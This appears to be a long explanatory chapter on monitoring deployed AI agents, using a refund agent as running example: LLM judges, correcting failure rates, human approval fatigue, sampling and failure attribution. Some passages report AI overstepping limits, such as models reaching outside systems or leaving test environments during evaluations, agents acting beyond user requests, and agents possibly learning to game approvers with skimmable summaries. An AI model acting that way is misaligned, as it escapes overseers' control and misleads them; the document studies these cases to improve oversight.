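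In this design, the judge receives only reports that trigger a rule, so it can't catch failures that the rules miss. To find new kinds of failure, an operator should also send the judge a random sample of unflagged reports.

Wu first ran the observer in shadow mode, where it recorded verdicts but sent no alerts. On its first run, it misclassified repeated star ratings as filler, an error that would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule, and the observer then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

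Before looking at the shadow results, Wu registered three conditions for going live: no recurring false alarm left unrepaired, at least one confirmed catch or a clean record, and almost no cost on quiet days. The observer met all three. The second is lenient because a detector that never fires would also meet it, and only the tests with disabled rules guard against that.

Wu also registered the rules for analysing the live results in advance. The observer issued no verdicts in 12 observed days. Under those rules, Wu had to report precision as undefined rather than 100%, because there were no flags to be right or wrong. Another 56 records up to 5 October contained no verdicts, so the observer's live performance is still unknown. Fixing the rules in advance is well worth copying, because the people who build a detector usually also decide whether it works.

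Meanwhile the observer had ten silent failures of its own.

| What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| It looked for its list of jobs in the wrong places and scanned three disabled jobs for five days | Its own report mentioned a stale warning, and a person traced the cause |
| It read the first 2,000 characters of a sound report and announced that the report was cut off | A person checked the report |
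| It saved the results of trial runs as if they were real | Audit of its code and data |
| Its own test programs wrote invented failures into its records for about two months | A data check before it went live |
| It never loaded the setting that would take it out of shadow mode | A check of the switch before it went live |
| On its first live day, it added verdicts too late to affect the scores | Audit |
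| It displayed the judge's confidence that a report was clean as confidence that it was faulty | Audit |
| It would have recorded success on a day when it failed to write its report | Audit |
| It twice accused a working filter for duplicate links of being broken | A person read its reports critically |
| It recognised only three kinds of job failure, although the jobs recorded more | Audit |

A false report that a text had been cut off led to the rule about quotations. The observer's ordinary operation alone revealed none of the ten faults, although one of its reports contained a clue to the first. An eleventh was found in September. When a source ran several times a day, the observer had been reading only the last instalment.

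People still caught the new errors. In August, Wu noticed that one report contained a made-up credibility label and too high a rating for a social-media source. The observer had missed both errors, and Wu added a sixth rule based on them the same day. As in Wu's earlier study, there is one system and one operator, and Claude helped build the observer and write about it. The counts are too small to give reliable rates, but the ten failures are a convincing reason to test a judge as regularly as the agent it grades.

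### How AI laboratories review their own agents

The largest developers use language models to review far more of their agents' work than people could. At OpenAI, a language model reads the runs of internal coding agents after they finish. In March 2026, IT Brief Australia reported that the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, which people then reviewed. Many of these conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

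OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it measures recall only on problems that people noticed, so the monitor's recall on unnoticed problems remains unknown.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that read the records of most internal agent use afterwards, and an automated reviewer that examines changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. It also describes a real-time classifier used in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations. If a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

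Anthropic added its real-time classifier after its models had reached outside systems during evaluations. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the fact. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a much wider retrospective search identified four evaluations in which this had happened. A 1% random sample would have had about a 96% chance of missing all four, so there is little alternative to automatically reviewing every record when events are this rare.

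Anthropic also reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated monitors' flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for longer. A detector's recall therefore overstates how many faults an organisation catches if reviewers reject correct flags.

Anthropic publishes some of the results in system cards with each model release, risk reports every three to six months and more frequent separate reports on model behaviour, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These reviews are mainly for detecting misaligned behaviour, so their low alert rates are weak evidence of how often an agent makes an honest mistake when handling a refund.

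### Correcting a judged failure rate

Suppose a judge flags 6.3% of the refund agent's runs in a month. The shop should not report a failure rate of 6.3%, because the flags include false alarms and leave out missed failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the two sources of flags:

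flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If people's labels show that the judge has a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 (again illustrative figures), the result is

(0.063 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.013 ÷ 0.65 = 0.02

The true failure rate is 2%, less than a third of the share of runs the judge flags. Of the 6,300 flagged runs, 1,400 are real failures and 4,900 are false alarms. Using this judge's flagged share as the failure rate would overstate any true rate below about 14% and understate any rate above it.

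The corrected failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. With the same flagged share, it would be 0.5% if the specificity were 94% and 3.5% if it were 96%. At 93% the formula gives a negative number, a sign that the measured specificity is wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the human labels. With 200 good runs and 100 failed ones to measure the judge on, the illustrative estimate of 2% would have a margin of almost five percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,000 good runs.

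People could reach the same margin by grading about 750 random runs and ignoring the judge. For a single measurement of a rare failure, the judge may therefore save no labour. It is more useful for tracking changes over time, because the shop can reuse the labels as long as the judge and the agent stay the same. If the flagged share rose from 6.3% to 7.0%, the true rate would have risen by about 1.1 points (0.7 ÷ 0.65), and a small error in the specificity would hardly affect that figure.

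The denominator in the correction is the same index that Fiedler measured. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the labels. Fiedler found a more stable method for weak judges. People grade a random sample of the month's runs, and the team adjusts the sample's failure rate according to how much the share of runs the judge flags differs between the sample and the whole month. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased if the graded runs differ in kind from the rest. Drawing the sample at random from the same month largely avoids this problem.

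Neither method makes it safe to reuse old labels after the model changes. In Fiedler's biology test, applying one model's calibration to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. A team that replaced its agent's model but kept the old recall and specificity could make the same mistake and switch back to the old agent even though it was worse.

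## Human review and reports from users

Automatic grading still depends on people reading runs, because a model judge has to be tested against their verdicts. People help monitor an agent in three ways: employees approve actions before the agent takes them, reviewers read a sample of finished runs, and users complain when they notice something has gone wrong. The table shows what each of these could reveal about the refund agent's five ranked failures, assuming an employee has to approve every refund.

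| Failure | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promised but not made | No, the payment fails after the approval | Yes, with the payment records | Usually, once the money is late |
| Refund paid twice | Only if the request lists earlier refunds | Yes, with the payment records | Rarely, because the customer gains |
| No identity check | Only if the request shows earlier steps | Yes, from the trace | Rarely, because the order's owner may never know |
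| Eligible customer refused | No, there is no refund to approve | Yes, if the reviewer knows the policy | Only if the customer doubts the refusal |
| Unnecessary hand-off | No | Yes | Rarely |

Only approval can prevent harm, but it covers just the actions the agent proposes. Reviewers can find every type of failure in the table, but they miss most individual cases because they see only a sample. Complaints can come from any run, but only about problems that customers notice and care enough to report.

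### How many organisations rely on people

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the most detailed study of how organisations check working agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems in production or in a pilot.

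| Finding | Share | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 |
| A language model judges it | 52% | 31 |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% | 31 |
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The team has no benchmark set (tasks with known correct answers) | 75% | 20 case studies |

"People" here includes experts who test an agent during development and employees who approve its actions in live use. Respondents could select several methods, so the 74% who use human checks may include some who rely mainly on other methods. In the case studies, every team that used a model judge also used people. Some had the judge score its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

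Teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Building a benchmark can take months of expert labelling, and some outcomes are known only later. For example, an AI agent that handles insurance may make a mistake that nobody notices until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

These percentages are rough. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network, most of the case-study teams were in the Americas, and they distributed the survey mainly through Berkeley events and social media. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation because every question was optional. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the 95% interval around 74% would run from 57% to 86%. The researchers advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They studied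 only agents that had reached users, so they can't show that human checking helped those agents succeed.

Newer surveys found similar results. LangChain, which sells tools for evaluating agents, collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*, which put human review at 60% and model judges at 53%. The survey's question differed from Pan and colleagues', so the lower figure for human review doesn't show a decline. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies that winter and found that a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. Another third relied entirely on small sets of examples inspected by hand.

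The most recent figures come from *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, a survey Notion conducted with two other companies in May and June 2026. Human approval was the most common way of controlling agents, at 73%. Among respondents who used agents, 90% let them change data, up from 52% a year earlier. Most of those who did required a person in the loop, but 25% of agent users gave their agents full autonomy. In *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey, Yaron (2026) reported that informal "vibe review" was still the most common way to evaluate AI systems, and cautioned that the results describe the respondents and not the whole industry.

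### The habit of approving

Human approval protects customers only if the person reviewing a request would refuse a bad one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone is little evidence of whether users would refuse a bad request, because most of the requests are probably safe.

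Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the test to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate fatigue, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. But testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so even after a large correction, most would still have been approved.

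People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the seven, and an automated reviewer let through roughly 45%, so the large advantage that Anthropic measured does not hold for every reviewer and task.

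A third group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They usually agreed when the agent asked, and the group let through about 60% of the extra actions. Some participants may have welcomed these actions, so the approvals were not necessarily all lapses of attention.

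Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) suggest that users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code is in that file.

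Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent also makes people worse at it over time. A person who no longer does the work gets less practice and loses the knowledge needed to recognise a mistake. Long stretches without a problem reduce vigilance, and the volume of material to review encourages shortcuts. The failures that most need a person are rare and unfamiliar, so they are the hardest for a reviewer in this state to catch. Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an "irony of automation". In the shop, an employee who approves the agent's refunds all day but never decides one could forget the exceptions in the policy.

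Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals from tired reviewers could make the agent worse. If a developer trains the agent using approval as a sign of success, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Their position paper takes much of its evidence from older kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own work. Anthropic's test gives some direct support for the loss of attention within a session. A lasting loss of skill among people who oversee agents is plausible, but nobody has measured it as directly, and the training loop remains a hypothesis. But shortcuts are already common among experts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct,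 the same assumption that let Wu's silent failures last so long.

### Better requests, and fewer of them

Defenders of human approval can reply that people stop paying attention because they get too many requests with too little information. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People are clearly reading the plans, though some of those rejections must be matters of taste.

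*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better review screen leads to better decisions. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary invoice totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

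They divided 80 volunteers among four screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
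| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the action's consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8 points after adjustment, but the interval ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more, so this step may have had no effect. The last screen also needs a program that works out what the action will do, and in a separate test that program missed 11% of violations. Since half the requests were unsafe and each person saw only 12, the study can't show whether the benefit would last over months in which nearly all requests are safe.

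When the refund agent requests approval for a $250 refund, the request should show from the records whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity and whether the order has had earlier refunds.

A clearer display can also give false reassurance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with the interface, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error with it, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who missed errors often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

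The agent can also ask for approval less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions without asking and only logs them. For medium-risk actions, it notifies a person, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. It waits for approval before anything costly or irreversible. The refund agent could look up an order in the first tier, send a $40 refund in the second and hold a $250 refund in the third.

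Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. But if people approve only selected runs, they never review a run that the selection rule wrongly treats as routine. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies in which the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

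Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools would help, but object that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. They recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without the agent, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This seems the most valuable measure for the shop because it shows how often reviewers miss errors. If employees refuse 14 of 20 planted bad refunds, their recall is about 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. The shop has to make sure that planted refunds can't pay out if approved.

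### Drawing a sample of finished runs

Reviewing finished runs serves two purposes, estimating how often the agent fails and collecting failures to repair, and each needs its own sample.

To estimate the rate, the shop draws runs at random from the whole month, including refusals and hand-offs. It should draw them from the list of requests in its customer service system, so that it doesn't leave out runs without a trace. Reviewers then read each trace along with the result of the end-state check.

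Suppose they read 300 random runs and find no failures. That doesn't prove a rate of zero. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 good runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Even if a sample of 300 runs contains no failures, a month of 100,000 runs could still include almost 1,000.

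Suppose the reviewers find six failures in 300 runs, as expected at the refund agent's illustrative rate of 2%. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 900 to 4,300 failures a month. The failure rate could double from one month to the next without the samples clearly showing it. Quadrupling the sample would about halve the width of the interval, with 24 failures in 1,200 runs giving 1.3% to 3.0%.

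These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they catch only 70%, finding no failures in a sample of 300 puts the rate below 1.4% instead of 1%, and finding six suggests a true rate of 2.9%. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch provides an estimate of that percentage.

A random sample of 300 runs will usually contain none of the month's 60 skipped identity checks, so the shop also needs a targeted sample of runs that are more likely to have failed, such as runs a detector flagged, refusals close to the 30-day limit and the first runs after a tool change. The illustrative detector from the first section had a precision of about 25%, so reading 300 runs it flagged would turn up about 74 failures, compared with six in a random sample of the same size.

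Pooling the two samples would give 80 failures in 600 runs, or 13%, more than six times the true rate. Reading more flagged runs next month would push this figure up even if the agent hadn't changed. As with selectively stored traces, the shop has to weight each group by its share of all runs, a step that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for any sample drawn in groups. Flagged runs make up 6.5% of the month's runs, so their failure rate should get 6.5% of the weight in the overall rate. This works only if the shop draws runs at random within each group, so it can't weight runs that an engineer picked because they looked interesting.

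The same work recommends reading some unflagged runs to estimate how many failures a monitor misses. Reading only flagged runs gives no information about misses. The estimate requires a large sample, since one failure among 300 unflagged runs is compatible with anything from about 55 to 1,740 missed failures in the month. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of those.

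The shop can put both samples in one queue without telling reviewers which sample each run came from. Reviewers who know may expect failures in the targeted sample and skim the random one. The record should still show each run's sample so that an analyst can separate the results afterwards.

### Why ratings and complaints mislead

Users can see some outcomes that the shop's records don't show. In Wu's system, a person found most of the silent failures, but Wu owned the system and read its reports closely. The shop's customers see only their own cases, and what they report depends on the kind of failure. The complaint rates in this table are illustrative.

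| Failure | Cases per month | Share of customers who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promised but not made | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| Unnecessary hand-off | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Eligible customer refused | 450 | 4% | 18 |
| Refund paid twice | 90 | 2% | 2 |
| No identity check | 60 | 0% | 0 |

Missing refunds account for 45% of the failures but 95% of the complaints. Wrongful refusals, which ranked earlier as the most damaging failure, account for 3% of the complaints. A shop that set its priorities by counting complaints would work on missing refunds, which its customers had already noticed, before wrongful refusals.

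Ratings have a similar bias, because people with strong feelings are more likely to leave one. Suppose 10% of 100,000 customers are unhappy, and 40% of the unhappy customers leave a rating but only 10% of the others do. Then 4,000 unhappy customers and 9,000 others respond, so 31% of the ratings come from unhappy customers. If the shop then makes its rating form easier to find and 20% of the others respond, the unhappy share drops to 18% even though the service hasn't changed.

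Customers can also misjudge how well the agent served them. A rating form usually appears when the conversation ends. The kettle customer, who has just read that $40 is on its way, might well give five stars and only discover several days later that the money hasn't arrived. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

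Despite these weaknesses, user feedback is often the main evidence that monitoring helps people. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and industry sources, found that evaluations of monitoring measure technical detection far more often than effects on people or business results. When evaluations include people's judgements, these come mainly from user feedback.

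The shop can get better evidence by asking a random sample of customers a factual question a week later, such as "Has your refund arrived?" Some won't answer, but the shop can use its payment records to compare their refunds with those of the customers who did. It should also treat each complaint as a lead to other failures. An engineer who finds the word "preview" in the kettle customer's trace can search for it in the traces of all other refunds since the payment provider's change, including those of customers who never complained.

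## Finding the step that caused a failure

After an end-state check or a reviewer finds that a refund run failed, the shop still has to find out where it went wrong. Failure attribution means identifying the step that caused the failure, and the agent responsible if there are several. This is difficult because a trace can contain several mistakes, some of them harmless, and the damage often becomes visible long after the mistake that caused it.

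### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers call the step that caused a failure the decisive step, but they define it differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable.

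Suppose the shop divides its work between two agents. An order agent talks to the customer, and a payment agent checks that the order matches the complaint and then issues the refund. The customer with the broken kettle has also bought a toaster.

| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order agent | Finds two orders: a kettle for $40 and a toaster for $25 |
| 2 | Order agent | Requests a refund for the broken kettle but gives the toaster's order number |
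| 3 | Payment agent | Opens the order, which lists a toaster |
| 4 | Payment agent | Refunds $25 without comparing the order with the request |
| 5 | Order agent | Tells the customer that the kettle refund is on its way |

Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the order agent is to blame at step 2, because correcting the order number there would have saved the run. But the payment agent could still have noticed the toaster, and failure became inevitable only when it sent the money at step 4. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the payment agent is therefore to blame at step 4. They chose this definition deliberately, because if a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run stays recoverable until that agent misses it. The customer notices the problem only several days later, when $25 arrives instead of $40.

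The shop should record both steps because they suggest different repairs. A better hand-over message would prevent this mistake, while a working check at step 4 would also catch wrong order numbers with other causes.

Some failures have no point of no return. In the original kettle run, a second call to the payment tool could have made the refund even after the agent's closing message. Naagarajan and Streif call such a failure an omission.

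Even experts find it hard to label the step that caused a failure. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

### Asking a language model to find the step

Zhang and colleagues published their labelled runs as Who&When, the starting point for most later work. Of the 184 failures, 126 came from teams of agents that a program had assembled for individual tasks, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. The researchers gave GPT-4o the traces in three ways:

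- Whole trace at once: the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether it contains a mistake, stopping at the first one it finds.
- Halving: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains. A run of 100 steps takes about seven rounds, and one wrong choice rules out the correct answer.

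The table averages the results over both kinds of team, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole trace helps a model compare the agents, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model then has trouble finding one detail in a long text. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, each of the three methods almost never named the right step. The two reasoning models tested, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not reliably do better.

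A rough answer can still save an engineer time. On the Magentic-One runs, the whole-trace method came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of cases. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most failures. A monthly count of how often each agent is blamed may therefore be more reliable than the result for any single run.

### Fuller traces and newer methods

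Who&When records each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that the missing inputs made reliable attribution impossible for at least 21% of the failures in the dataset. In the toaster run, a trace without inputs wouldn't show whether the payment agent received the wrong order number or received the right one and changed it.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs with complete inputs, tool logs and system descriptions. A model that could search these traces identified the agent responsible for the failure in 66% of runs and the step that caused it in 30%. With outputs alone, it identified the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the improvement in finding the step.

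Early mistakes were hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found 52% of decisive steps in the last third of the run but 8% of those in the first third. Giving the model the whole trace at once produced a step accuracy of 28%, against 17% for going step by step, whereas in Who&When going step by step was more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect that the later steps of their longer traces contained too much text for the model to handle. A team should therefore compare the methods on its own traces before choosing one.

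*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method meant to separate a mistake from its later symptoms. EMFA starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied the information. In the toaster run, this would lead from the false message at step 5 through the $25 payment to the order number at step 2. A language model then follows the chain forwards, marking where an error entered and whether later steps passed it on or corrected it. EMFA looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It ends with at most four candidates, and a model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

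With GPT-4o, EMFA named the right step in 50% of the runs by generated teams and 33% of the runs by Magentic-One. Liao and colleagues present both as the best results so far, but their comparison leaves out an earlier system, RAFFLES, which Naagarajan and Streif list at 52% and 28%. On the Magentic-One runs, EMFA beat the next-best method, CHIEF, by only two runs out of 58. Liao and colleagues call EMFA's last stage "counterfactual verification", but it only has the model predict what a repair would do, without running the repaired version.

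Training a dedicated model may help more. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a step accuracy of 63% on a different test set, where the three methods from Who&When scored 18% to 22%. A team would first need a large collection of labelled failures to train on.

### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif argue that a method can score well on these benchmarks without analyzing the run. They tested a rule that always names the last step as the cause. On three of their sets of simulated airline and retail failures, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the other methods they tried matched it.

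The labels explain this. As the section on automatic checks noted, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. In the rest, the label went by convention to the place where the agent gave up, usually near the end. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based on position was right 44% of the time, against 43% for random guessing. (Guessing does so well because many of these runs were very short.)

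Judges that use a different definition also score lower under this convention. On one set of airline runs, a model judge tended to name an early mistake as the decisive step and scored 41%. With instructions to count giving up as the decisive step, it scored 85%.

Deliberately adding errors avoids the convention but can leave other clues to their location. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures made by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset, the agent's trace contained no reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

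Naagarajan and Streif's correction measures how much a method gains over the best rule that ignores the content:

1. Score three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step, along with random guessing.
2. Choose the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this many times and average the results.
3. Subtract that accuracy from the method's own, and test whether the gain could be due to chance.
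4. When comparing several methods, adjust the test for the number of comparisons.

They also applied the idea to ten published results on Who&When. The best simple rule was to name the first step as the cause of failure for the generated teams (16% correct) and the last step for Magentic-One (12%). In the table, gains are in percentage points, and bold marks those whose 95% interval lies above zero.

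| Method | Accuracy, generated teams | Gain | Accuracy, Magentic-One | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 52% | **+36** | 28% | **+16** |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | 43% | **+27** | not tested | |
| CORRECT | 38% | **+22** | 17% | +5 |
| AgenTracer | 37% | **+21** | 21% | +9 |
| CHIEF | not tested | | 29% | **+17** |
| Best original Who&When result | 25% | +10 | 9% | −3 |

Six of the ten results hold up. The methods behind them evidently use information from the content of the run, while the original Who&When methods may not. A slightly better rule, always naming the second step, scores 26% on the generated teams, which is above the best original result there but well below the newer systems. Naagarajan and Streif did not test EMFA, but the same subtraction gives it gains of about 34 and 21 points, similar to those of the methods that hold up.

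None of the methods they ran themselves showed skill on agent runs after the correction. Judges looking for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions did, so the correction can detect real skill. But the corrected score still measures agreement with labels, which can be wrong or reflect an arbitrary convention.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

An engineer can test a suspected step by restoring the databases and the agent's context to their state just before it, changing only that step and letting the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about the cause of a failure needs evidence from such a test or from a method that such tests have validated. An engineer who only reads the finished trace can't distinguish a cause from something that merely tends to accompany failure.

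A successful replay is not enough by itself, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare it with a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same process:

causal repair = success rate after the changed action − success rate after the original action

Thirteen current models were tested on 62 failed runs in a simulated shop's back office. Each model read the whole run, was told that the run had failed, and proposed a replacement action for one step. The original agent then continued the run five times after the replacement and five times after a placebo.

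In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about a late delivery. Rewriting the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of the five placebo runs, a causal repair of 80 points. Another model instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of the five placebo runs did, a causal repair of −60 points.

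The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51 points of causal repair, with an interval from 40 to 63. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and five failures were not repaired by any model. Always changing the last step lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45 points to 28. The placebo was necessary because replaying a random step unchanged led to success 28% of the time.

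These results come from one simulated environment, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also selected failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts, so rare mistakes may be harder to repair. A successful repair also doesn't always show where the failure began. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a change at either step can make the run succeed.

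A model that is good at explaining failures may not be as good at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol monitored the same failing runs in progress, without knowing how they would end, its interventions gained 31 points, compared with 45 when it reviewed the finished runs. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

A replay is also reliable only if the original state is fully restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed, and saving that position removed every difference.

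An engineer should compare a restored copy with the original run, because comparing two restored copies would have missed the fault. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final result was the same every time, so the test doesn't show how often such faults lead to a wrong diagnosis. With a model rented from a supplier, the engineer may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and would then have to run many continuations and compare success rates.

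### From a complaint to a confirmed cause

When the toaster complaint arrives, the engineer should first try to reproduce the failure by running the same request perhaps ten times in a test copy of the shop's systems, where refunds move no money. If nearly every attempt fails, the fault is systematic. If only one fails, later comparisons will need many more runs. The test copy has to match the live systems in the ways that affect the failure. For the original kettle failure, it would need the payment provider's new default setting, because the failure would not occur without it.

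The engineer then replays the recorded run with nothing changed. This means restoring the state before the suspected step, checking that the tools return what they returned originally, and letting the agent continue several times. If the results don't match the original run, the engineer has to fix the restoration before using it to test any explanation. If they do match, these continuations serve as the control for those tests.

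The engineer then replays the run with one thing changed. A model judge can suggest what to change, such as the order number at step 2 or the missing comparison at step 4. Each change needs its own replay, because making both at once could fix the run without showing which one mattered. The replay also has to start before the $25 refund is paid. Correcting the order number in the agent's context after that would combine a correct request with a wrong refund, which never happened in the original run.

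Five continuations can reveal only large effects. Suppose three of five succeed with the change and one of five succeeds without it. If the change made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With 20 continuations each and the same success rates (12 successes against 4), that probability is about 1%.

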